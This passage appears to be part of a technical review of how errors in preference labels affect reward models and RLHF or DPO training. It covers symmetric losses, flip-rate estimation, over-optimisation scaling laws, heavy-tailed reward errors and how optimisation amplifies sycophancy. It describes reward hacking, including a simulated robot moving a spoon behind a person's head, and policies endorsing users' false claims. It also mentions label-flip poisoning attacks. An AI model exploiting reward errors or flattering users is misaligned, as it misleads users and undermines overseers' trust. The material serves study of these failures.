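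$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

Flipped labels rescale the loss and add a constant, and neither changes which scores minimize it. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't have this property, because its penalty for a mistake keeps growing with the model's confidence.

A drawback of symmetric losses is that they recover only the order of the answers. With unlimited labels, a 51% preference and a 99% preference both push the gap between the two answers' scores up without limit, so its size after training depends on the network and the training settings. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a policy trained on correctly ordered scores will improve on its starting model, but it may not be the best available policy, because that depends on how much better one answer is than another.

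They also argue that their method handles one-sided errors, such as those of a labeller who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. The proof covers labellers who err more often when the better answer comes first in the pair, provided that the order is arbitrary. A preference for GPT-4's answers is different because it doesn't depend on the order. Someone who always picks GPT-4 gives the same labels as an accurate labeller would if GPT-4's answers were always better, so no loss function can correct them. The example also violates the paper's assumption that each kind of error occurs less than half the time.

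Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge another limit: their theory assumes the same flip rates for all items, but they expect labellers to make more mistakes on similar answers. A symmetric loss then gives less weight to the error-prone pairs, so it wouldn't necessarily restore accuracy in the example with the friendly answers.

The benefits were modest on real preference data. Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model directly on 20,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with reference answers. With 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with the sigmoid loss won 82.1% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, compared with 79.6% and 55.5% for ordinary DPO. Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO (79.7% and 55.2%), even though the researchers gave it the exact rate of the flips they had added. They could not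 give it the rate of errors already in the data.

### Estimating flips pair by pair

If errors vary from pair to pair, a method could try to estimate a flip rate for each one. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the single $e$ with a rate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair and fit the reward to the recorded labels through

$$\tilde P = (1-\varepsilon_x)P + \varepsilon_x(1-P)$$

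The method estimates each pair's flip rate, $\varepsilon_x$, from the answers' lengths, how well the policy predicts their text, and the gap between their current scores. Training alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the policy. When a pair's estimated flip rate exceeds one half, the method treats the label as reversed.

However, the labels show only $\tilde P$. An observed 62% could come from an 80% preference with 30% flips, a 70% preference with 20% flips or a 62% preference with none. Xu and colleagues' method chooses between these explanations by assuming that flips depend on the chosen features in a particular way. Their proof that the estimated flip rates converge to the true rates also assumes that the features vary enough across the data and that the reward is already accurate. The last assumption is nearly circular, since the reason for estimating flips is to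 get an accurate reward. In practice, the method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes.

The features also limit which errors the method can represent. They include the average length of the two answers and how much they differ in length, but not which answer is longer. The method can therefore learn that labellers make more mistakes on long answers, but not that they favour the longer one.

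Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for suspect labels in another way in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the models' scores for each reply. For about 25% of the training pairs, the models on average scored the rejected reply higher than the chosen one, even though they had trained on the opposite label. In one such pair, a user asks how to study for a test. The chosen reply is "That's a tough one", and the rejected reply gives a paragraph of sensible advice.

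To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation set. Its labels matched the originals on 16.4% of the pairs with the most negative gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps nearest zero and 95.6% of those with the largest positive gaps. A reward model trained only on the 20% of labels with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set.

These results are good evidence that the suspect labels go against the general pattern in the data, and many of them are surely mistakes, like the label on the study advice. But the method shares Cleanlab's weakness of treating an unexpected label as a wrong one. All ten models learned from the same labels, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake that most labellers share.

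### Corrupting labels on purpose

Several teams have added errors to training labels and measured how often the resulting scores pick the right answer on unaltered labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (March 2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues randomly replaced varying shares of the labels in HelpSteer2, which record the strength of a preference in seven steps from −3 to +3. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs on which guessing scores about 50%. Average accuracy fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% with a quarter replaced, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all.

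Replacing 75% of the labels with random ones reverses only about 32% of all labels and turns another 11% into ties, because a random label has the right direction about three times in seven. A reward model that still gets 72% right after this replacement is therefore less robust than the 75% figure suggests. The table uses this conversion to put three experiments on a roughly common scale. Xu and colleagues' figures are for the score implied by a DPO-trained policy, and the flips in their experiment depend on the pair.

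| Data and method | No added errors | About 10% reversed | About 20% | About 30% | About 40% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, loss using preference strength | 84.3% | 80.4% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 53.2% | Afsharrad and colleagues |
| Pairs of handwritten digits, Bradley-Terry loss | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% | Nishimori and colleagues |
| Pairs of handwritten digits, symmetric (ramp) loss | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% | Nishimori and colleagues |
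| UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, estimated flip rates | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | Xu and colleagues |

Accuracy declines, gradually in most rows, even though random flips preserve the order in theory. The theory assumes unlimited labels. Nishimori and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of digit images, in which the larger digit was usually the right choice. They trained a network on these pairs for 100 passes, and with that many passes the network can memorise individual flips.

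The last row's strong result for estimating flips comes from a test that favoured the method. Xu and colleagues generated the errors with a rule based on features of the pairs, and the estimated flip rates correlated at 0.935 with the simulated ones when the method could use only the answers' lengths. The simulated errors must therefore have depended heavily on length. Human errors may depend on things that none of the features capture, such as whether a labeller knows chemistry.

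Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves each label one step up or down with equal chance. A "slightly better" can become a tie or a "better", but never a "slightly worse". Despite its name, the noise doesn't systematically favour certain answers, such as long or flattering ones. Accuracy was still 84.6% when they applied it to every label, which shows that errors about the strength of a preference do little harm when they cancel out.

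All these experiments add errors to labels that already contained some. The "clean" test labels for UltraFeedback, for example, are GPT-4's ratings with the closest decisions removed. The experiments therefore measure the damage done by the added errors, but not by the original ones.

### Why held-out accuracy misleads

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which come from the same dataset but are not used in training. If a share $e$ of those labels is randomly flipped, a reward model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of $(1-2e)a + e$. When 20% of the labels are flipped, a perfect model scores 80%, a model with 95% true accuracy scores 77%, and one with 85% scores 71%. These scores are too low, but they still rank the models correctly.

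Shared biases are worse because they can reverse the ranking of reward models. Suppose that labellers wrongly choose the longer answer on 10% of pairs, in both the training and the test data. A reward model that is always right scores 90% on the test data and one that has learned the labellers' mistake scores 100%, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the biased one.

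Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. In Afsharrad and colleagues' comparison on RewardBench, an ordinary reward model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points, and their own model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5. The drop in average size is harder to interpret than the drop in number, because their method includes a penalty that probably compresses all the model's scores.

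Testing a reward model on correct labels can't show how it scores answers unlike those in the dataset. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated robots. They call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but a policy trained on it behaves poorly. They used a formula for the true reward to generate 52,326 preferences between pairs of robot movements, so the labels contained no mistakes.

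| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward should have depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network learned something close to "the further back the spoon, the better", which gives the same ranking as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. During training, the robot learned to score even higher by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

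The learned reward also gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the training algorithm had successfully optimised the reward it was given. Mistakes in the preferences made the problem worse. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller, including one who chose the wrong movement 10% of the time. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high while the policies' performance fell sharply, and some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

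Tien and colleagues used small networks and tasks with a few measurements, so their failure rates don't apply to language models. The underlying problem still applies, because many scoring rules can agree on the labelled answers but disagree on the answers a policy later writes.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Benchmarks for reward models avoid some of these problems by using new prompts and more carefully checked labels. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. Code checked whether an answer followed a precise instruction, people verified every mathematics item, and two language models had to agree on whether an answer was factually accurate. An error that both models missed would still be in the benchmark.

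Malik and colleagues then tested whether a high benchmark score predicts usefulness. For best-of-n selection, they had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers per prompt, using the same prompts for every model. Benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers, but best-of-n only tests how well a reward model judges answers from an unchanged policy.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Here the benchmark could identify poor reward models but not rank the decent ones. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies when their base model and training prompts matched the policy's. Without that match, even high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They recommend copying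 the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the finished model, but this also copies any faults in the recipe's preference labels.

*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Because the comparison involves only two reward models, it shows that such a divergence can happen but not how often.

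*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a weaker version of the same problem. Scores on the original RewardBench tracked the general quality of reward models, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better policy on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers. How easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. For instance, a 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer and longer answers, but answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

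Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly than those of other benchmarks with the results of both best-of-n selection and PPO. A benchmark can achieve this only if its labels reflect what the trained policy's users want, so the question becomes whether the test labels, rather than the training labels, are valid.

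## How reward errors grow when a model is optimised

An error in a reward model does no harm until training or selection favours high-scoring answers. The harm then depends on how large the error is, how weak the KL penalty is, and how often the starting model writes answers that the error scores too highly.

### Why a small bonus has a large effect

The formula for the best possible policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, follows from rewriting the training objective. For one prompt, the expected score minus the KL penalty is

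$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The values in the last denominator aren't probabilities, because over all answers they add up to some number $Z$ instead of 1. Dividing them by $Z$ gives a proper policy, $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

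$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training the policy can't change $Z$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. When we compare two answers to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{\,(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

If the reward model scores A too high by $\delta$, the odds of A against B are $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times what they would be with a correct reward.

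Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 points to any answer that agrees with the user, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The odds of agreement then rise by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$. Optimisation would raise the rate of agreement from 50% to 95%, or from 10% to 69% if the starting model agreed less often.

| KL penalty strength ($\beta$) | Factor on the odds | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
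|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |

The Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of 0.3 when labellers choose the agreeable answer only 57% of the time.

Optimisation enlarges justified differences in reward in the same way. Suppose an answer that corrects the user should score 0.5 points higher than one that agrees, but the bonus for agreement cuts that lead to 0.2. With $\beta$ = 0.1, training still lowers agreement from 50% to 12%, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that training had worked. With a correct reward, agreement would have fallen below 1%.

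Randomly flipped labels mostly shrink the gaps between scores. This has roughly the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, so a developer can partly compensate by lowering $\beta$. Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't work for a bonus for agreement, because any value high enough to suppress the bonus also suppresses the useful things the reward model has learned.

### Which way the policy drifts

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so the average effect on a behaviour is less obvious than in an example with two kinds of answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked it out for the best possible policy. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The change in how often the policy endorses the claim is

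$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where the covariance and the average on the right are taken over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the correcting ones.

With a strong KL penalty, a simpler rule is enough. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, the change is approximately

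$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\times\big(\text{average score of agreeing answers} - \text{average score of correcting answers}\big)$$

For a starting rate of 50%, a gap of 0.3 and $\beta$ = 1, this gives a rise of 7.5 percentage points, close to the exact 7.4. For a starting rate of 1%, the rise is only 0.3 points, so weak optimisation raises the rate only slightly when the model almost never endorses the false claim to begin with.

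When the penalty is weak, the kind of answer with the higher average reward can still become less common. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.2, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 1. Agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.1. If the starting model agrees half the time, optimisation with $\beta$ = 1 lowers agreement slightly, to 49%. With $\beta$ = 0.1 it raises agreement to 99.7%, because the policy writes the charming answers nearly every time. A developer who tested a reward model only with a strong penalty could therefore be wrong about whether it raises or lowers agreement when the penalty is weak.

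Best-of-n selection behaves similarly. Shapira and colleagues show that it favours traits that correlate with a high value of $U^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. With 16 draws, $U^{n-1}$ is 0.86 for an answer that beats 99% of the others and 0.00003 for a median answer.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap in scores back to the labels. The reward model can learn how to score agreement against correction only from *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each mixed pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that labellers choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and data are unlimited, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when the average of these logarithms is above zero. If the assumption fails, the result still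 holds as long as the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

A reward model can favour correction on average even when labellers usually prefer agreement, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the false claim is dangerous. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are then 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ −0.11, which favours correction.

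Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since people tend to like answers that share their misconceptions. Nobody has tested this. The agreement biases measured in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena can't show whether it is true, because in both datasets people judged answers to their own prompts.

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction that subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at the starting model's rate. Of the policies that meet this condition, the correction produces the one closest to the policy ordinary training would produce. In the example with the 0.3-point bonus, the penalty is 0.3 points. The method needs a program that can detect both a false claim and an endorsement of it, and a policy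 trained against such a program may learn to agree in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection.

To study how reward scores affect a model's behaviour, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all of them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

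The researchers then drew ordinary answers from a chat model and kept the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy rose with the number of draws on questions where the reward model scored endorsement higher, and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the score gap predicts the direction of drift, especially since they had measured the gap on answers from a different model. The result also means that these reward models scored the truth higher on most questions. The experiments used finished reward models, so they don't test whether biased labels caused the gaps.

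### When a low average error is not enough

A reward model can have a very small average error and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 from the starting model gets 2 points too many, and that all other scores are correct and equal. The average error is 0.0002 points. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the odds of the overrated answer rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the optimal policy gives that answer 99.998% of the time. With $\beta$ = 0.5, it gives that answer about 0.5% of the time.

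An answer with a small starting probability $q$ makes up most of the model's output after optimisation if its undeserved lead in reward exceeds $\beta\ln(1/q)$. If $q$ is 1 in 10,000, this threshold is 0.92 points at $\beta$ = 0.1 and 4.6 points at $\beta$ = 0.5. A test on a few thousand ordinary answers would probably not include this one, and so would miss the error.

Theorists measure this kind of failure as *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 regret result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, in which a policy trained on the fitted scores can fail even when the Bradley-Terry fit converges to the right reward as data accumulate. A policy trained on deliberately pessimistic scores, which are reduced for answers the data give little information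 about, can succeed if the comparisons cover the right kinds of answer.

How bad the failure can get depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the score into true usefulness plus an error, and compared light-tailed errors with heavy-tailed ones. An error is *light-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, and *heavy-tailed* if that chance falls more slowly.

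Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ points is $1/t^2$, so errors above 1,000 points have a probability of one in a million. A policy that produces answers with such errors 1% of the time gains 10 points on average at a KL distance of about 0.08. A policy that produces answers with errors of a million points once in 100,000 answers gains the same 10 points at a distance of about 0.00015. If the probability were instead $e^{-t}$, a policy that produced answers with errors above 1,000 points 1% of the time would have a KL distance of about 10.

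When errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty offers hardly any protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that there are policies that score arbitrarily high while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful than it. They don't claim that training must find these policies. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the best policy arbitrarily useful.

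Kwa and colleagues looked at two open reward models and found scores that appeared light-tailed, including on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average by only about 0.02 points, but would produce a KL distance of 13 because the sequence is so improbable. This is reassuring about those two models, though light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors in practice are probably not independent of usefulness. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the scores, but a cap would not remove a 0.3-point bonus for agreement.

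### How over-optimisation looks when researchers measure it

Researchers need a measure of true quality at every stage of training to tell whether a policy is getting better or merely scoring higher. Asking people each time costs too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

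At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two formulas and depend on the proxy. In each formula, $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ describes how fast it wears off. With best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL distance of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws per prompt to reach. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

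The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the winner, so the labels contained no errors by its standard, but the policies still over-optimised. Cleaning labels alone can't prevent over-optimisation, because a limited reward model trained on limited data will still score some answers wrongly.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely did better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but one pass over four times as much data did substantially better.

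Larger proxy reward models were also less prone to over-optimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL distance as a smaller policy's. Like early stopping, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

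They also analysed a simple kind of random error. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each point gained on the proxy brings an expected

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold score. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold scores, 80% of the gain is real. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less efficient but never makes the gold score fall. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies must have had errors of another kind, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data. This supports the view that random error is comparatively harmless, provided that it stays random once the reward model has learned from it.

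*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that, across reinforcement learning, true reward often rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised, and derived a rule for when to stop. A developer who can bound how far the proxy differs from the true reward stops optimising as soon as any reward within that bound would start to fall. The rule is safe but can forgo improvement in the true reward, because most other rewards within the bound would still be rising at that point.

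### How many labels support how much optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed KL distance, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution and no policy can gain more than

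$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats optimisation as picking the highest of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution. That draw lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and a KL distance of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ of them, so $m$ is roughly the smaller of $2pM$ and $e^K$.

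Extra labels therefore bring steeply diminishing returns. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by about 24%. The formula also implies that the KL distance the policy is allowed to move should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller allowance leaves information in the labels unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

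To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to prompts from LMArena's 2025 release. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and recorded the highest true gain each could produce on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. This is much stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

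They repeated the test with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The same curve still explained about 95–96% of the variation. This is limited evidence that reward models tolerate label errors, because these errors were very mild. They fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, and the Bradley-Terry loss assumes this pattern of choices, so with enough data it recovers the true reward. The good fit also shows only that the gain grows in the same way with more labels. The gain at any given number of labels may still be smaller.

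Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies. They selected from, or reweighted, answers that a fixed model had already written.

### An accurate reward model can still train a policy badly

Label error can also slow a policy's improvement without steering it towards worse answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study *reward variance*, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the answers that the policy is likely to write. If the model scores them all nearly the same, the policy gets little information about which to prefer, even if the model ranks them all correctly. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold.

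The main experiment again used a large reward model as the true reward. It trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models on a common scale, including one altered to rank every pair correctly but give the answers in each pair nearly equal scores. This model improved the policy much more slowly than models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with some imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

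The experiment also shows why accuracy on a dataset's own answers can be misleading. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from UltraFeedback but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's answers, correctly ranked 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs. Reward models trained only on UltraFeedback answers tended to train the policy poorly and cause over-optimisation.

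Reward variance matters for label error because random label flips shrink large gaps between scores more than small ones. This can make the scores separate good answers from bad ones less well, even after rescaling. For best-of-n selection, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice because only the ranking matters.

### How much damage label errors do

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler, whose 2024 table of noise rates is also the source of the often-quoted range for labelling errors. They had a 770-million-parameter model write eight answers to each prompt, grouped the answers into four pairs, and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to set the correct label for each pair. They corrupted the labels, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and counted how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. The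 tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering questions from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

Errors were added to the labels in three ways. Some labels were flipped at random, some were flipped more often when the two answers were close in quality, and some were derived from true scores with normally distributed noise added. At the same error rate, all three did about the same damage.

Below an error rate of 30%, each further 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The paper's main result, that 10 points more noise can lower performance by 30 points, comes from this higher range. Some of this steeper decline is unavoidable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Even at 45%, the trained model beat its starting model more than half the time, and only completely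 random labels made it worse than the starting model.

A stronger KL penalty didn't help and sometimes hurt, as one would expect if random errors already act like a stronger penalty. Dropping uncertain pairs helped when errors fell mainly on close pairs, even if it removed more than half of the data. But Gao, Alon and Metzler used the true reward to decide which pairs were uncertain, and a developer whose labels can't be checked doesn't have the true reward.

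The larger models that Nishimori and colleagues trained with ordinary DPO seem similarly robust. With 40% of the labels flipped, they still won more than half of their comparisons with reference answers.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) proved that randomly flipped labels can do little harm if the data are plentiful and clearly separated. In their model, prompts fall into two groups with opposite correct choices, and the language model represents each group as a cluster of points. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new examples stays close to zero until the flip rate comes within a small distance of one half, and this distance shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ as the number of examples $N$ grows. If the clusters are loose, the number of labels needed grows at least like $1/(1-2e)^2$ for a flip rate $e$, the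 same factor that Chowdhury and colleagues found for their robust loss.

Im and Li tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on statements that express or reject an attitude, with some labels flipped. Accuracy stayed steady up to high flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two groups of statements are far apart in the model's internal representations. It fell at lower flip rates for "desire to remove safety precautions", where the groups are closer together. An instruction-tuned version of the model was more robust to flipped labels, and a smaller model was less robust.

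These tests measure whether the model picks the right one of two given replies, so they don't show how good its own answers are. Most preference pairs are also harder to separate than statements for and against an attitude. Im and Li also suggest that the theorem applies when flip rates vary between examples, with the average rate in place of $e$, but that can't be right if the errors are concentrated in one group. If 60% of the labels are wrong in one of two equal-sized groups and none are wrong in the other, the average is 30%, but a model that fits the labels will get the first group wrong.

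In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5 on mathematics with rewards for correct answers, and flipped 40% of those rewards. Its accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when no rewards were flipped. Accuracy also peaked above 70% when they rewarded the model only for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking any answers. This second result suggests that the model already had most of the ability and needed little guidance to use it, which makes the first result weaker evidence that training tolerates wrong rewards.

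Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the wider claim that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards tolerates bad data. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, they argue that earlier findings relied on contaminated datasets and that truly noisy data significantly reduces reasoning performance.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains when errors in such rewards only slow learning and when they reverse it. The outcome depends on the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. When 40% of rewards are flipped at random, these chances are 60% and 40%. The difference is positive, at 20 points, so training still favours correct answers in the long run. If a reward accepted flattering falsehoods 60% of the time and honest corrections 40% of the time, the difference would be −20 points and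 training would favour the falsehoods. This could happen even with a lower total share of wrong rewards than in Lv and colleagues' experiment, if such questions were only a small part of the data.

The table shows which errors each study examined.

| Study | Errors examined | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Random flips, and errors concentrated on close pairs | Win rate of a policy trained with DPO |
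| Im and Li | Random flips, and errors concentrated on close pairs | Choice between two given replies |
| Aouad and colleagues | Errors concentrated on close pairs | True reward of selected answers |
| Lv and colleagues | Random flips of rewards for correct answers | Accuracy in mathematics |
| Shapira and colleagues | Existing reward models' preference for or against agreement | Sycophancy of selected answers |

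The first four studies, whether people cite them as evidence of harm or of tolerance, all used random errors, which favour no particular kind of answer. They therefore disagree less than they seem to: random errors are tolerable at moderate rates and harmful near one half. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping the labels of a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs as the standard test. Xu and colleagues object that real labelling errors depend on what the answers contain, and none of the four studies measures the damage from a shared bias.

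How the flipped labels are chosen can matter more than how many there are. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites attacks that reverse a small, chosen subset of pairs to steer the trained model towards a policy the attacker wants. The same number of random flips would mostly cancel out, so even a correct overall error rate is a poor guide to the damage.

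### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

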